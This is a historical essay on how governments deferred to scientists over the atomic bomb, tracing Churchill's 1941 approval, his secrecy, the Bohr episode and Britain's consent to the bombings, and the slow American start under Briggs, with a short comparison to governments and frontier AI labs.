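# When governments defer to researcher enthusiasm on transformative technology they do not understand

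## What does it mean for a government to defer to researchers on something it does not understand?

A government defers to researchers when it lets their judgement settle a decision that it cannot, or does not, assess itself. Governments do this routinely and mostly without harm. Health ministers, for example, do not rerun the statistics of drug trials. The stakes are higher with a transformative technology, meaning one that changes the general conditions of human life or relations between states, as nuclear weapons did. In August 1941 the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, told his military chiefs that he was "personally quite content with existing explosives" but that "we must not stand in the path of improvement". According to the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*, he then authorised a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb. *Lessons from the Development of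 the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) treats the bomb as the reference case for transformative technologies, partly because historians have studied it so closely and partly because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one, with different results.

Deference looks similar to ordinary delegation from outside. A minister who orders a bridge leaves the engineering to engineers, but he knows what the bridge is for, roughly what it should cost and what a failed bridge looks like. A leader who defers to researchers on a technology he does not understand could not tell a good outcome from a bad one without asking them.

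A leader can also make an informed gamble by funding a project he understands well and knows may fail. Ord compares the wartime bomb programmes to an all-pay auction, in which each government chose how much to commit and lost all of it if the sum was too small. A government that understands those terms and still bids has made its own decision. In practice, it can be hard to tell an informed gamble from deference. One argument before Churchill was that Germany might build the bomb first, and a leader can weigh that perfectly well without knowing physics or understanding much about the bomb itself.

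### Feasibility, magnitude and consequence

Feasibility is whether the technology will work, at a price and by a date the state can accept. Hiroshima removed any doubt that an atomic bomb was possible, as Ord notes, and the Soviet government enlarged its bomb programme again straight afterwards. Magnitude is the size of the direct effects. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister eleven days before Hiroshima, recalled knowing only that the bomb was bigger and much more powerful than an ordinary one (reprinted in Peter Hennessy's *The Nuclear Certificate*). Consequence is the technology's effect on politics and security. *Politics or physics?* (DeGroot, 2013) quotes Churchill as saying in 1944 that the new bomb "involves no difference in the principles of war", but gives no source.

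A leader can have one of these without the others. In a 1924 magazine article, Churchill imagined a bomb the size of an orange with the force of "a thousand tons of cordite". Sixteen years later, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940) gave the British government the first technical case for a practical atomic bomb. Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* put its energy at about that of a thousand tons of dynamite. So Churchill had roughly the right number long before he had to make any decisions about the bomb. But he had only a "dim understanding" of its revolutionary potential, according to Hymans (2009) in *Britain and Hiroshima*, and that is mostly a failure to understand consequences.

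Researchers have more authority on some questions than on others. Physicists knew more than anyone about whether a bomb would work and how big the explosion would be, so it was reasonable to defer to them on feasibility. Frisch and Peierls wrote that they did "not feel competent" to discuss the bomb's strategic value, but they set out some conclusions anyway. A government that accepts researchers' judgment on feasibility tends to accept the supposed consequences too, though perhaps nobody has examined them. Churchill relied on his science adviser, Frederick Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, for the physics, but deferred to no one on the politics. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr came to see him in May 1944, Churchill told him that he would be honoured to have a letter from him, "but not about politics".

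### Three failures

Accounts of governments and new technology often run together three failures that have different causes.

Late recognition happens when researchers warn or propose something and the government takes a long time to take them seriously. The obvious example is the American bomb programme, which spent three years in what Ord describes as a badly run and poorly funded committee. Uninformed approval happens when the government says yes, possibly quickly, without understanding what it is approving. Churchill's minute of 1941 is a possible example. A closed decision happens when a leader tells so few people about a decision that nobody able to question it hears of it.

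The clearest example of a closed decision also comes from Britain. The Chiefs of Staff had received the 1941 minute, but Churchill consistently refused to fully brief them, the Cabinet, or the ministers in charge of the three armed services. When Sir John Anderson, the minister who ran the British project, asked him in March 1944 to inform more people, Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin, as Hymans found in the prime minister's papers. Hennessy adds in *The Nuclear Certificate* that no British Cabinet or Cabinet committee took part in any nuclear decision before Attlee's premiership. After one conversation with a government scientist in February 1945, the King's private secretary knew far more about the bomb than anyone in the War Cabinet except Churchill and Anderson.

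"Able to question" has to mean more than technically competent, though. Anderson had done postgraduate work on the chemistry of uranium. He and Cherwell both pressed Churchill in 1944 to consider international control of the weapon, and so did Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington. These men were well informed, but Britain had no body that knew about the bomb and had the standing to make the prime minister answer.

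The distinction matters in practice because fixing one problem can worsen another. A direct line from the laboratory to the head of government would help with late recognition, but it would also make uninformed approval easier, since an enthusiastic proposal would arrive sooner and fewer people would read it on the way. Wider consultation opens up a closed decision but makes it somewhat slower and less secret. Keeping the circle closed did not prevent leaks, though. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, the British scientific study that had concluded in July that a uranium bomb could be built during the war, which left Soviet intelligence better informed than most of the British War Cabinet.

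### Fission, critical mass and the price of a bomb

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus by a neutron, an uncharged particle found in nuclei. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered it in uranium in December 1938. Each split releases energy and more neutrons (Frisch and Peierls used an average of 2.3). If more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of splits grows exponentially in a chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls estimated that in the right material the neutrons would multiply by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every four billionths of a second. For a useful explosion, the number of splits must grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and at that rate it grows by twenty in about a fifth of a millionth of a second.

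Natural uranium will not explode because 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which absorbs too many of the neutrons. The remaining 0.7% is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form (isotope) of the element that splits readily. Even pure uranium-235 will not explode if the lump is small, because too many neutrons escape through the surface. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of them. The critical mass is the amount at which fission produces just enough neutrons to balance those that escape. Frisch and Peierls calculated 600 grams, a sphere about four centimetres across, which was much too low. The Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of uranium, four-fifths of it uranium-235. By Ord's account, the bomb contained more than twice the critical mass for its design.

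Separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 was the expensive part. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by weight, repeating the process many times because the difference was little more than one per cent. Frisch and Peierls estimated that producing 100 grams a day would require about 100,000 separating tubes, each a metre and a half long. Isotope separation took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme.

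The cost of a bomb was roughly the critical mass multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram, and at the start of the war nobody had a good value for either. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published a critical mass of 44 tons. Within a year Frisch and Peierls, who assumed nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, estimated about a pound. A minister who thought the bomb a fantasy in 1939 had good scientific support. Bohr said that year that it could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory".

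### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. The companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They train a very large neural network on enormous quantities of text and other data rather than programming its abilities directly, and they find out much of what it can do by testing it afterwards. Labs often use a new model internally before the public or the government knows what it can do, a practice called internal deployment.

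Ord, who has AI partly in mind, says the comparison with the bomb is loose because there is no total war, the new technologies are not weapons, and companies may take the place of competing national programmes. That last difference changes what deference looks like. Somebody had to ask Churchill for money and factories, so his approval was a distinct, documented step. A company with private capital may not need the government's approval, so a government can defer to it by doing nothing.

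### Five questions for any case

1. Who proposed the work? A leader who went looking for a technology has probably formed some view of it. One who received a proposal may only have formed a view of the proposer.
2. What does the record show that the leader understood on the day of the decision? The answer can differ for feasibility, magnitude and consequence.
3. Who else could check? A single trusted adviser is not much of a check on himself.
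4. Could anyone have known the stakes at the time?
5. Would better understanding have changed the decision?

Churchill did poorly at checking the advice he received on the atomic bomb. Farmelo (2013) writes in *Churchill's Bomb* that Churchill discussed the weapon only with Lindemann and Anderson for most of the war, and that he excluded Henry Tizard, Britain's leading expert on applying science to military problems. Lindemann had a gift for explaining other people's physics but was, in Farmelo's words, "certainly not an expert on nuclear science".

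Much of what a government needed to know about the stakes of an atomic bomb was on paper by March 1940. The first part of the Frisch and Peierls memorandum is in plain English and requires no specialist knowledge. It says that the blast would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city, and that radioactive material would drift on the wind and might kill people several miles away. No shelter would work on a large scale. Britain could probably not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". The memorandum also covers a good deal of the strategic consequences, arguing that the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of a British one.

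They did not foresee the politics of the post-war world, but by the spring of 1944 others had. In a memorandum that March, Anderson told Churchill that the future held either international control or, before long, an arms race with the Soviet Union. Bohr (1944) warned Churchill in a letter of 22 May about what the weapon could do to relations between states. These documents show that somebody could have told Churchill of the danger, but they do not prove that he understood it.

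Whether understanding would have changed anything is the hardest of the five questions, and the example of Frisch and Peierls suggests it might not have. In early 1940 hardly anyone understood the bomb better than they did, and they doubted that Britain ought to use it. They still urged the government to start production "as soon and as rapidly as possible", because Germany might be doing the same.

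### Hindsight

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported that people who knew how an episode had ended judged that ending to have been more likely beforehand than did people who didn't know. The finding is well known, but the evidence for it is somewhat weaker than its reputation suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication from 2021 and two failures, including a 2025 study whose authors concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly.

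Hindsight can distort historians' accounts of what leaders understood. Alex Wellerstein, who studies nuclear secrecy, told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he suspects his colleagues have often filled gaps in the record with "what would make sense in retrospect". For example, most historians assume that President Harry Truman saw the final order for the atomic strikes on Japan, but Wellerstein has found no contemporary evidence that he did. In that case hindsight credits a leader with knowledge, on the assumption that somebody must have briefed him about something so important. It can also make a leader look more foolish than he was, because a remark about being content with existing explosives sounds different after Hiroshima. Or it can make him look more farsighted, as when Churchill's 1924 article gets quoted because its prediction came true. Churchill did some of this selecting himself.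 Farmelo recounts that while preparing his last great Commons speech in 1955, Churchill planned to show how far ahead of his time he had been by reading out a passage on nuclear energy from one of his old essays, which Lindemann had originally drafted.

Evidence that a government did not understand a technology has to come from the time, in a minute, diary entry or letter. The scale of the later consequences does not prove that decision-makers were ignorant. Raymond Aron, the French sociologist whom Hennessy quotes in *The Nuclear Certificate*, asked historians to credit past decision-makers with the same uncertainty about the future that everyone feels now. Attlee's statement that he knew "absolutely nothing" about the consequences of dropping the bomb is fairly weak evidence, because he made it some fifteen years later and, having been prime minister when the bombs fell, had reasons to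 remember knowing little. Churchill's scribble in the margin of Anderson's minute is much better evidence, though it shows his attitude to colleagues more than his grasp of the weapon.

Even good documents seldom give a clear yes or no. Wellerstein compares the problem to asking exactly when chemists discovered oxygen. At the time, people had partial understandings and overlapping interpretations, and only in hindsight does it look as though someone simply knew. Official minutes are also incomplete. The foreign secretary Ernest Bevin told a ministerial committee in 1946 that Britain's bomb needed a "bloody Union Jack on top of it", but the committee's record does not include those words. They are known because a scientific adviser who was in the room repeated them to the BBC in 1982.

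Decisions made in private leave the fewest records. When Churchill asked in 1953 how Britain had come to agree to the bombing of Japan, Cherwell replied that he was fairly certain Anderson had tried again in the spring of 1945 to bring the matter to Cabinet. Cherwell said he himself had supported the attempt, but he could find no papers on it.

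## What did Churchill approve in August 1941, and what did he think it was?

Four documents, written over seventeen months, led to the British bomb project. Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum in March 1940, and a committee of scientists developed the idea in the MAUD report of July 1941. Cherwell summarized the report in a minute to Churchill on 27 August. Churchill based his decision on that summary and replied three days later in a few lines.

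### From the memorandum to the MAUD report

The memorandum went to other scientists first. Mark Oliphant, the Birmingham physicist under whom Frisch and Peierls worked, took it to Tizard, who in 1939 had put the odds against an atomic bomb at 100,000 to one. The group that became the MAUD Committee first met in April 1940. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were officially enemy aliens, but they later sat on its technical sub-committee.

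Histories of the project give different yields for the bomb these people had in mind. One reason is that the yield depends steeply on how far the bomb exceeds the critical mass. In the technical part of their memorandum, Frisch and Peierls estimated the energy released before the uranium blows itself apart as

E = 0.2 M (r²/τ²) (√(r/r₀) − 1)

where M is the mass of uranium, r the radius of the sphere, r₀ the critical radius and τ the time in which the neutrons multiply by *e*. At the critical radius the last bracket is zero and there is no explosion to speak of. At twice that radius, with 4.7 kilograms of uranium, the formula gives about 4 × 10²⁰ ergs, roughly a tenth of all the fission energy in the sphere. They put a five-kilogram bomb at several thousand tons of dynamite and a one-kilogram bomb at about a five-hundredth of that. The thousand tons in their plain-English summary was a round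 figure for a bomb of no stated size.

The MAUD Committee (1941) estimated that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. After more than a year of work, the estimate of the uranium needed had risen and the expected yield had, if anything, fallen. A plant producing a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million, and the chemical company ICI thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. To convey the damage, the committee described the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile.

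Much of the committee's case was economic. It argued that uranium-235, though vastly expensive per pound, would be considerably cheaper than ordinary explosive for the energy released and the damage done, and would take fewer aircraft to deliver. The scientists' own comparison with existing explosives matters for interpreting Churchill's later remark about being content with them.

Frisch and Peierls had doubted whether Britain could use a weapon that would kill so many civilians. The committee did not repeat that doubt in the general part of its report. It warned that the area around the explosion would be dangerous to life for a long period, but it listed the "large moral effect", presumably meaning the effect on enemy morale, among the bomb's main attractions. Its one remark about the world after the war was that the effort would not be wasted even if peace came first, since no nation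 would risk being caught without "a weapon of such decisive possibilities".

The committee asked for the highest priority and for closer collaboration with the United States. It admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because even the smallest possible bomb needed a critical mass of separated uranium. It also said that no really large expenditure would be necessary until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the separation plant. Under the committee's plan, approval in the summer of 1941 meant providing priority, staff and a pilot plant while leaving most of the £5 million in spending for later, which makes Churchill's light tone a little easier to understand.

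### Cherwell's minute and Churchill's answer

Cherwell knew about the work independently of the report, because he or a representative normally attended the technical committee's meetings. He was especially useful to Churchill for his short summaries. "Prof 10 lines please" was a regular request, according to Ruane (2022), and Cherwell wrote Churchill more than 2,000 minutes during the war. Steven Shapin, citing Farmelo's book in the London Review of Books, notes that only a few dozen of the technical minutes dealt with nuclear matters. Farmelo thinks Churchill gave the subject no thought for almost a year after the Battle of Britain.

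In the minute of 27 August, Cherwell reported that the people working on the bomb put the odds of success within two years at ten to one in favour. He himself would go no higher than somewhere between two to one against and even. He still wanted to go ahead because, as he wrote in a passage that the Churchill Archive essay quotes, it would be unforgivable to let the Germans build the bomb first and so "defeat us in war or reverse the verdict after they had been defeated".

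That is a respectable argument for a gamble, and Churchill could follow it without any physics. He also had an adviser who had marked down the researchers' confidence a good deal, which is more scrutiny than the word "enthusiasm" suggests. What he lacked was anyone to mark down the adviser. (C. P. Snow later built a general case against the single scientific adviser on Cherwell's career.)

Cherwell also told Churchill that whoever possessed the bomb "would be able to dictate terms to the world". Ruane uses the line to explain Churchill's conduct that autumn, but his note traces it to the minute of 27 August. If the note is right, Churchill had read the line, or at least had it on his desk, three days before he wrote that he was content with existing explosives.

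Churchill's minute of 30 August went to the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three armed services. They agreed that Britain should make the bomb at home and test it, if necessary, on "some lonely, uninhabited island". Shapin points out that this made Britain the first country to officially commit to building nuclear weapons. The project took the cover name Tube Alloys, and Anderson became the minister responsible.

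Scientific review came after Churchill's approval. In September, a panel of the government's Scientific Advisory Committee reviewed the MAUD report under Lord Hankey, the minister whose private secretary was Cairncross, and it reported towards the end of the month. The panel supported the project but thought two years was too short and suggested between two and five. Waiting for the review would probably not have changed Churchill's answer, but the government had already decided by the time it received the only independent check on the timetable.

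It is hard to tell how seriously Churchill took the project in the following months. On 11 October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their atomic work or even run it jointly. Churchill usually answered Roosevelt at once, but this time he took two months and replied ambiguously, according to the London Review of Books article. Ruane attributes the coolness to Cherwell, who wanted the bomb to be British. Most other government scientists thought Cherwell far too hopeful about what Britain could do alone, but Churchill did not ask them. When Cherwell changed his mind a year later, the Americans no longer wanted an equal partner. Churchill might well have delayed his reply whether he believed that the bomb would decide who dictated terms to the world or thought it a minor matter.

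In August 1945, sixteen days after Hiroshima, Churchill wrote to Anderson that without Cherwell he would not have turned "the full power of the State" on what was then "a remote and speculative project". The bombing probably influenced the first phrase, and the second matches the papers of 1941 better.

### Keeping the circle closed

The Chiefs of Staff approved the project in 1941 and then heard very little more about it. On 21 March 1944, Anderson asked for the Chiefs, the War Cabinet and the service ministers to be briefed. Churchill scribbled "What can they do about it?" and minuted "I do not agree". *The Nuclear Certificate* prints a note in which Cherwell reminded him of this nine years later. Anderson tried again in April and got the same answer.

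In November 1944 Churchill let the Chiefs hear about the German atomic programme, though Britain's own remained largely a mystery to them. Hymans finds that Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, "knew little and understood less" in mid-1944. Lord Mountbatten, who was fighting the Japanese as Allied commander in South East Asia, complained to Truman in late July 1945 that nobody had told him.

Secrecy was a fair reason for keeping the number of people small, but it does not explain the marginal note, where Churchill objected that his colleagues would be no use. John Ehrman, who wrote the official history of British strategy at the end of the war, attributed the Chiefs' silence in 1945 to deference to American primacy in the Pacific. Hymans argues instead that they did not know enough to have an opinion, and the evidence favours his explanation.

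### Anderson, Bohr and the Hyde Park memorandum

In a memorandum of March 1944, Anderson proposed a briefing and a committee under the foreign secretary to study the prospects for international control of atomic weapons. He also suggested, more cautiously, that Britain and the United States invite the Russians to help shape a scheme "in the near future". He told Churchill he was convinced that control was the better course and that Cherwell agreed. Churchill rejected all of it with little explanation.

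Anderson next sent Bohr, a more famous man. Hymans shows from the British archives that officials managed Bohr closely, although histories usually present him as campaigning alone. In his first letter on the subject, sent to Anderson and dated 16 February 1944, Bohr credited him with raising the concern in their last conversation. Halifax and his deputy in Washington spent weeks helping Bohr organize his thoughts. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, worried about Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" and insisted that he prepare a short, clear summary. Cherwell decided to accompany Bohr to Downing Street to show Churchill that Bohr did not speak only for himself.

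Bohr and Churchill met on 16 May 1944. (DeGroot's article in Physics World puts the meeting in late May, but Bohr's follow-up letter, which mentions Churchill's permission to write, is dated the 22nd.) Churchill kept interrupting to talk to Cherwell about other things, and the half-hour meeting ended with Churchill's remark about letters and politics. Bohr said afterwards, "He scolded us like two schoolboys."

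At this meeting Churchill is also supposed to have said that the bomb involved "no difference in the principles of war", the best-known evidence that he misunderstood it. The remark is poorly sourced. DeGroot has Churchill saying it to Cherwell, while Hillsdale College, which publishes on Churchill's life, writes that he "allegedly" said it to Bohr. Hymans does not use it, although it would support his case. Churchill may well have said it, since it sounds like him and fits how he behaved, but the evidence is too weak to support an argument.

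In June, Anderson got Churchill to agree at least to discuss the post-war problem with Roosevelt. Meanwhile, Anderson and his colleagues tried to reach Roosevelt first, hoping that Churchill would listen to a president. The British coached Bohr throughout. He approached Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice he knew, who got him an appointment with Roosevelt for 26 August. Bohr came away thinking that Roosevelt was sympathetic.

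He was wrong, or Roosevelt changed his mind. Three weeks later, at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders signed a short memorandum, published as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). They first rejected telling the world about the bomb to reach an agreement on "its control and use". When a bomb was ready, it "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Anglo-American collaboration would continue after the war. In the last item, they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to ensure that he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

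Anderson, Cherwell and Halifax talked Churchill out of acting against Bohr, but they stopped promoting him. When Bohr wanted to go back to America in the summer of 1945, Anderson had resolved to keep him in London "until after the weapon has been used", and British officials cited difficulties with his flight.

None of this looks like deference to scientists. In 1937 Churchill had warned newspaper readers against a world controlled by scientists, who he thought should have no more influence on policy than dentists. But he treated Anderson and Halifax in much the same way, and they were not scientists by trade.

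### How Britain consented to the bombings

The Quebec Agreement, which Churchill and Roosevelt signed in August 1943, gave Britain a formal say in the use of the bomb. Neither country could use the weapon against anyone else, or pass on information about it, without "mutual consent" (quoted in International Churchill Society, 2013).

On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Wilson, the British military representative on the joint committee in Washington, reported that the Americans would soon need an answer. Anderson wrote to Churchill about it on 2 May, and Churchill replied on 21 May. Anderson drafted instructions for Wilson the same day, and Churchill returned them with small changes on 18 June. At the end of June Anderson asked for final authority, and Churchill initialled the paper on 1 July. Wilson gave British consent in Washington on 4 July. The process took 65 days, and for 47 of them the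 papers were waiting for Churchill. The correspondence was mostly about the proper form of consent. Churchill gave a blanket approval that covered both Hiroshima and Nagasaki and would have covered further cities.

There is little sign in any of this of the Hyde Park memorandum's "mature consideration". Some people did have doubts. Cherwell had told Churchill in March 1945 that Britain could no longer intervene in the American debate but need not worry, because the Americans understood the danger of an arms race and would surely propose something before they used the weapon. Halifax went on his own initiative to Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, to raise the possibility of giving the Japanese 48 hours' warning. Churchill claimed in his memoirs that there was never a moment's discussion of whether to use the bomb, which was more or less true because he had prevented that discussion himself.

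### Did Churchill see only a bigger explosive?

Hymans argues that until 22 July 1945 Churchill thought of the bomb much as he had in 1941, as an improvement on existing explosives. If Hymans is right, Churchill consented easily because he did not realize the decision was momentous.

The official historians explain the consent differently. John Ehrman, and later Margaret Gowing, who wrote the history of the British atomic project, held that the British knew their opinion counted for little because America was running the Pacific war and had built the bomb. By making no trouble, Britain might secure atomic cooperation afterwards. This explanation fits Cherwell's resigned attitude in March 1945 quite well, but it fits Churchill badly. On 18 July, over lunch at the Potsdam conference, he urged Truman to soften the demand for Japan's unconditional surrender, which suggests he thought he had some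 say in the Pacific war.

A group of mostly American historians, whom Hymans calls revisionists, credits Churchill with much more foresight. Barton Bernstein writes that within months of Pearl Harbor, Churchill recognised the bomb's likely importance after the war and wanted it as a deterrent and perhaps a threat, chiefly against the Soviet Union. Martin Sherwin adds that Britain's best claim to a share was the need to win the war, so British diplomats stressed wartime use. These historians can point to how hard Churchill fought for the partnership. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and was not fond of the British, called him the project's "most effective and enthusiastic supporter" in either country.

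Hymans argues that Churchill cared more about the partnership than about the bomb. Churchill's great ambition was to bind Britain and America together, eventually with a common citizenship, and a shared secret project was a good way to start. The Quebec Agreement gives this some support, because in it Churchill let the American president decide whether Britain could have an atomic power industry after the war. That would be a strange concession if he had prized the technology for itself. In May 1944 he told Cherwell that the association with the United States must be permanent and that he had "no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us".

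The rest of Hymans's case depends on how Churchill acted in 1945. The slow paperwork is the weakest evidence. In those nine weeks the war in Europe ended, the coalition government broke up and Churchill fought a general election, so many other papers must have been delayed too. His anger when Truman postponed the Potsdam conference is stronger evidence. Truman wanted to have tested the bomb before he met Stalin, and if Churchill had seen the bomb as leverage against the Soviets, he should have understood that at once. But he may simply have been unwilling to risk eastern Europe on an untested device while American troops were going home, which is how the leading revisionist, Gar Alperovitz, explains his anger.

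Potsdam provides better evidence, because an independent witness recorded Churchill's change of mind as it happened, and it reversed a policy he had held for years. Churchill heard about the successful test in New Mexico by telegram on 16 July, from Stimson on the 17th and from Truman on the 18th, but he showed little sign of excitement. On the 22nd he read the full report of the explosion. Stimson, who was there, recorded his reaction in a passage that the US State Department's *Editor’s Note* reproduces. Churchill said he now understood why Truman had been "a changed man" at the previous day's meeting with the Russians, and that he felt the same way. He had always opposed telling the Soviets anything, but now he was inclined to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations. The next day he told Field Marshal Sir Alan Brooke, the head of the army, that "we can just blot out Moscow". Britain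 had formally consented to the bombings eighteen days before Churchill read the report.

A draft letter from March 1945 suggests that "only a bigger explosive" is too strong. Churchill was replying to Eden, who wanted to bring France into the atomic circle. He wrote that keeping the secret even six months longer would matter if there were "a show-down" with Russia, or even with the French leader, Charles de Gaulle. Hymans gives this little weight, because Churchill loathed de Gaulle and cut the strongest claims from the version he sent. But a draft is often a better guide to what someone thinks than the final letter, and in this one Churchill connected the bomb with a confrontation with Russia four months before Potsdam. Still, it is only one document, and Hymans is right that there is little solid proof of any view of Churchill's motives before July.

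### The prophet of 1924 and 1931

Churchill's journalism is a more general problem for Hymans. The 1924 article with the orange-sized bomb was titled "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", which is a question about consequences. In "Fifty Years Hence", in December 1931, he told his readers that nuclear energy was incomparably greater than any source in use and that scientists lacked only "the match to set the bonfire alight". In March 1933 he chaired a lecture by Lindemann in a Westminster mansion on the newly discovered neutron, which turned out to be the missing means of releasing that energy. In August 1939, after Lindemann had briefed him on fission, he wrote that the human race was "crawling nearer" to being able to destroy itself completely.

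Farmelo concludes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* that no leader involved in the early development of nuclear weapons was better prepared, but that Churchill was more effective as a nuclear visionary in his writing than in his politics. Ruane's account helps explain this gap. Lindemann spent a week at Chartwell, Churchill's country house, working with him on the 1924 article, and in their joint journalism Lindemann supplied the science and Churchill the prose. Much of the vision came from H. G. Wells, who had written in 1914 about "atomic bombs" destroying whole cities. The articles show that Churchill had met the idea of such a weapon and could write about it memorably, but not that he recognised it when it arrived as a plan for gauzes, gas and a £5 million factory, with a yield that the committee illustrated with a shipload of ordinary explosive.

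The minute of 30 August 1941 is weak evidence of how well Churchill understood the bomb. He liked to joke in his official papers, and around that time he ordered a new anti-tank weapon with the memo "Make one million. WSC." He could have written the line about existing explosives as a joke about the world needing a larger bang, while understanding the stakes perfectly well, or he could have taken the proposal for just another gadget. The minute does show that he approved the bomb as an "improvement", on his adviser's recommendation, and that he felt no need to tell the Chiefs of Staff what it might do to the world. Cherwell had almost certainly told him about those effects, so the minute is not evidence that he was uninformed.

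The stronger evidence that Churchill did not understand what he had approved comes from the next four years. He turned away everyone who wanted to discuss the bomb's consequences, then changed his mind within days of reading the results of the desert test. He took Cherwell's word on whether the bomb was feasible, and he had a fair estimate of the power of the one the committee described. He had written about the consequences since 1924, but he seldom let them affect a decision until July 1945.

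Something similar may have happened with the hydrogen bomb. When Churchill heard of the Soviet test in August 1953, he remarked that the world was now as far from the atomic bomb as the atomic bomb had been from the bow and arrow. Farmelo thinks Churchill did not grasp the hydrogen bomb's destructiveness until six months later, when he read a report of an American congressman's speech.

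## Why was the American government slow to act, and who decided when it did?

Roosevelt heard about the atomic bomb in October 1939, almost two years before Churchill approved one, but the American government did very little for most of that time. He gave the question to a few cautious officials and accepted their pace. He did not start to rely on Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's war research and wanted a quick answer on whether a bomb was possible, until the autumn of 1941.

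### Einstein's letter and Briggs's committee

The physicists approached the navy first. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and got his colleague Enrico Fermi a meeting. The navy expressed interest and asked to be told of any progress, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history that the government released days after Hiroshima. That summer two Hungarian-born physicists, Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, drafted a letter to Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. It warned that Germany might be working on a uranium bomb and urged the government to secure uranium ore and support research.

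Alexander Sachs, an economist, took the letter to the White House on 11 October. By the usual account, Roosevelt grasped the threat at once, telling Sachs that he wanted "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up" and telling an aide that this required action. He then appointed a committee of three: Lyman Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, and two ordnance officers.

The committee met ten days later with Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller. Szilard then set out his plan for Briggs in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (Szilard, 1939). He wrote that a chain reaction looked "quite possible" in about 100 tons of graphite and 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide, but that nobody could yet predict with any assurance whether the experiment would work. This honest uncertainty was unlikely to win over an ordnance officer. On 1 November the committee reported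 to Roosevelt that both atomic power and an atomic bomb were possibilities. *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history, traces the first government money, $6,000 in February 1940, to the committee's recommendation to buy graphite and uranium oxide.

Briggs's temperament was part of the reason for the delay. Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained early in 1941 that Briggs was "slow, conservative, methodical" and used to the pace of a peacetime bureau. By the time the committee met in April 1940, it had heard that the Germans were reserving a large part of a Berlin institute for uranium research. It still made no definite recommendation, because it was waiting for a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs.

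In June 1940 Roosevelt put the committee under Bush's new National Defense Research Committee. For security reasons the reorganised committee had no foreign-born members, although Szilard, Wigner, Teller and Fermi had supplied most of the urgency so far. (Wigner and Teller still gave advice through a member.)

The committee was also pursuing a goal that led away from the bomb, a chain reaction in natural uranium using neutrons slowed down by graphite. According to the Smyth Report, three questions guided the work in the summer of 1940: whether a chain reaction was possible, whether uranium-235 could be separated on a large scale, and whether pure enough materials existed. They did not include how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, which Frisch and Peierls had tried to calculate that March. Ord notes that the Americans did not consider a bomb using fast neutrons for two years, until the British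 told them about it. A bomb using slow neutrons would fizzle because the heat would drive the uranium apart too early. Given what his committee was studying, Briggs's caution was more reasonable than it looks now.

By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while Bush's organisation had approved several million dollars for the radar laboratory at MIT.

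### Two reviews that missed the bomb

Briggs himself asked for an impartial review in the spring of 1941. Bush passed the request to the National Academy of Sciences, which appointed a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton, Karl's brother.

Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* of 17 May recommended six months of much more intensive work and listed three military uses. Aircraft could scatter violently radioactive material over enemy territory, though not before 1943. Atomic power could drive submarines and other ships, but not until at least three years after the first chain reaction. The third use was bombs, which the committee hardly expected before 1945. The committee thought separating isotopes was less urgent than working on natural uranium, and it assumed, as Briggs's people did, that a bomb would work with slow neutrons.

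The reviewers probably took that assumption from the people they were reviewing. They spent the first of their two meetings with Briggs's committee, and they supported their own view by citing the agreement of its members and the investigators they had consulted. They did warn that it would be dangerous to let another country get ahead.

Bush was troubled by the emphasis on power, and he asked for a second report on the engineering. Two industrial engineers joined the group and, with Compton away in South America, William Coolidge submitted the report on 11 July. It largely endorsed the first report, and Bush was again disappointed. A week later his committee approved another $267,000 for the work.

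### The MAUD report and the third review

The British sent Briggs their papers, including the MAUD report, and he filed them away without showing them to his scientists. Mark Oliphant flew over in August 1941 to find out why nobody had answered. Appalled, he went directly to Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. Ord credits Oliphant and Lawrence with winning the argument in Washington.

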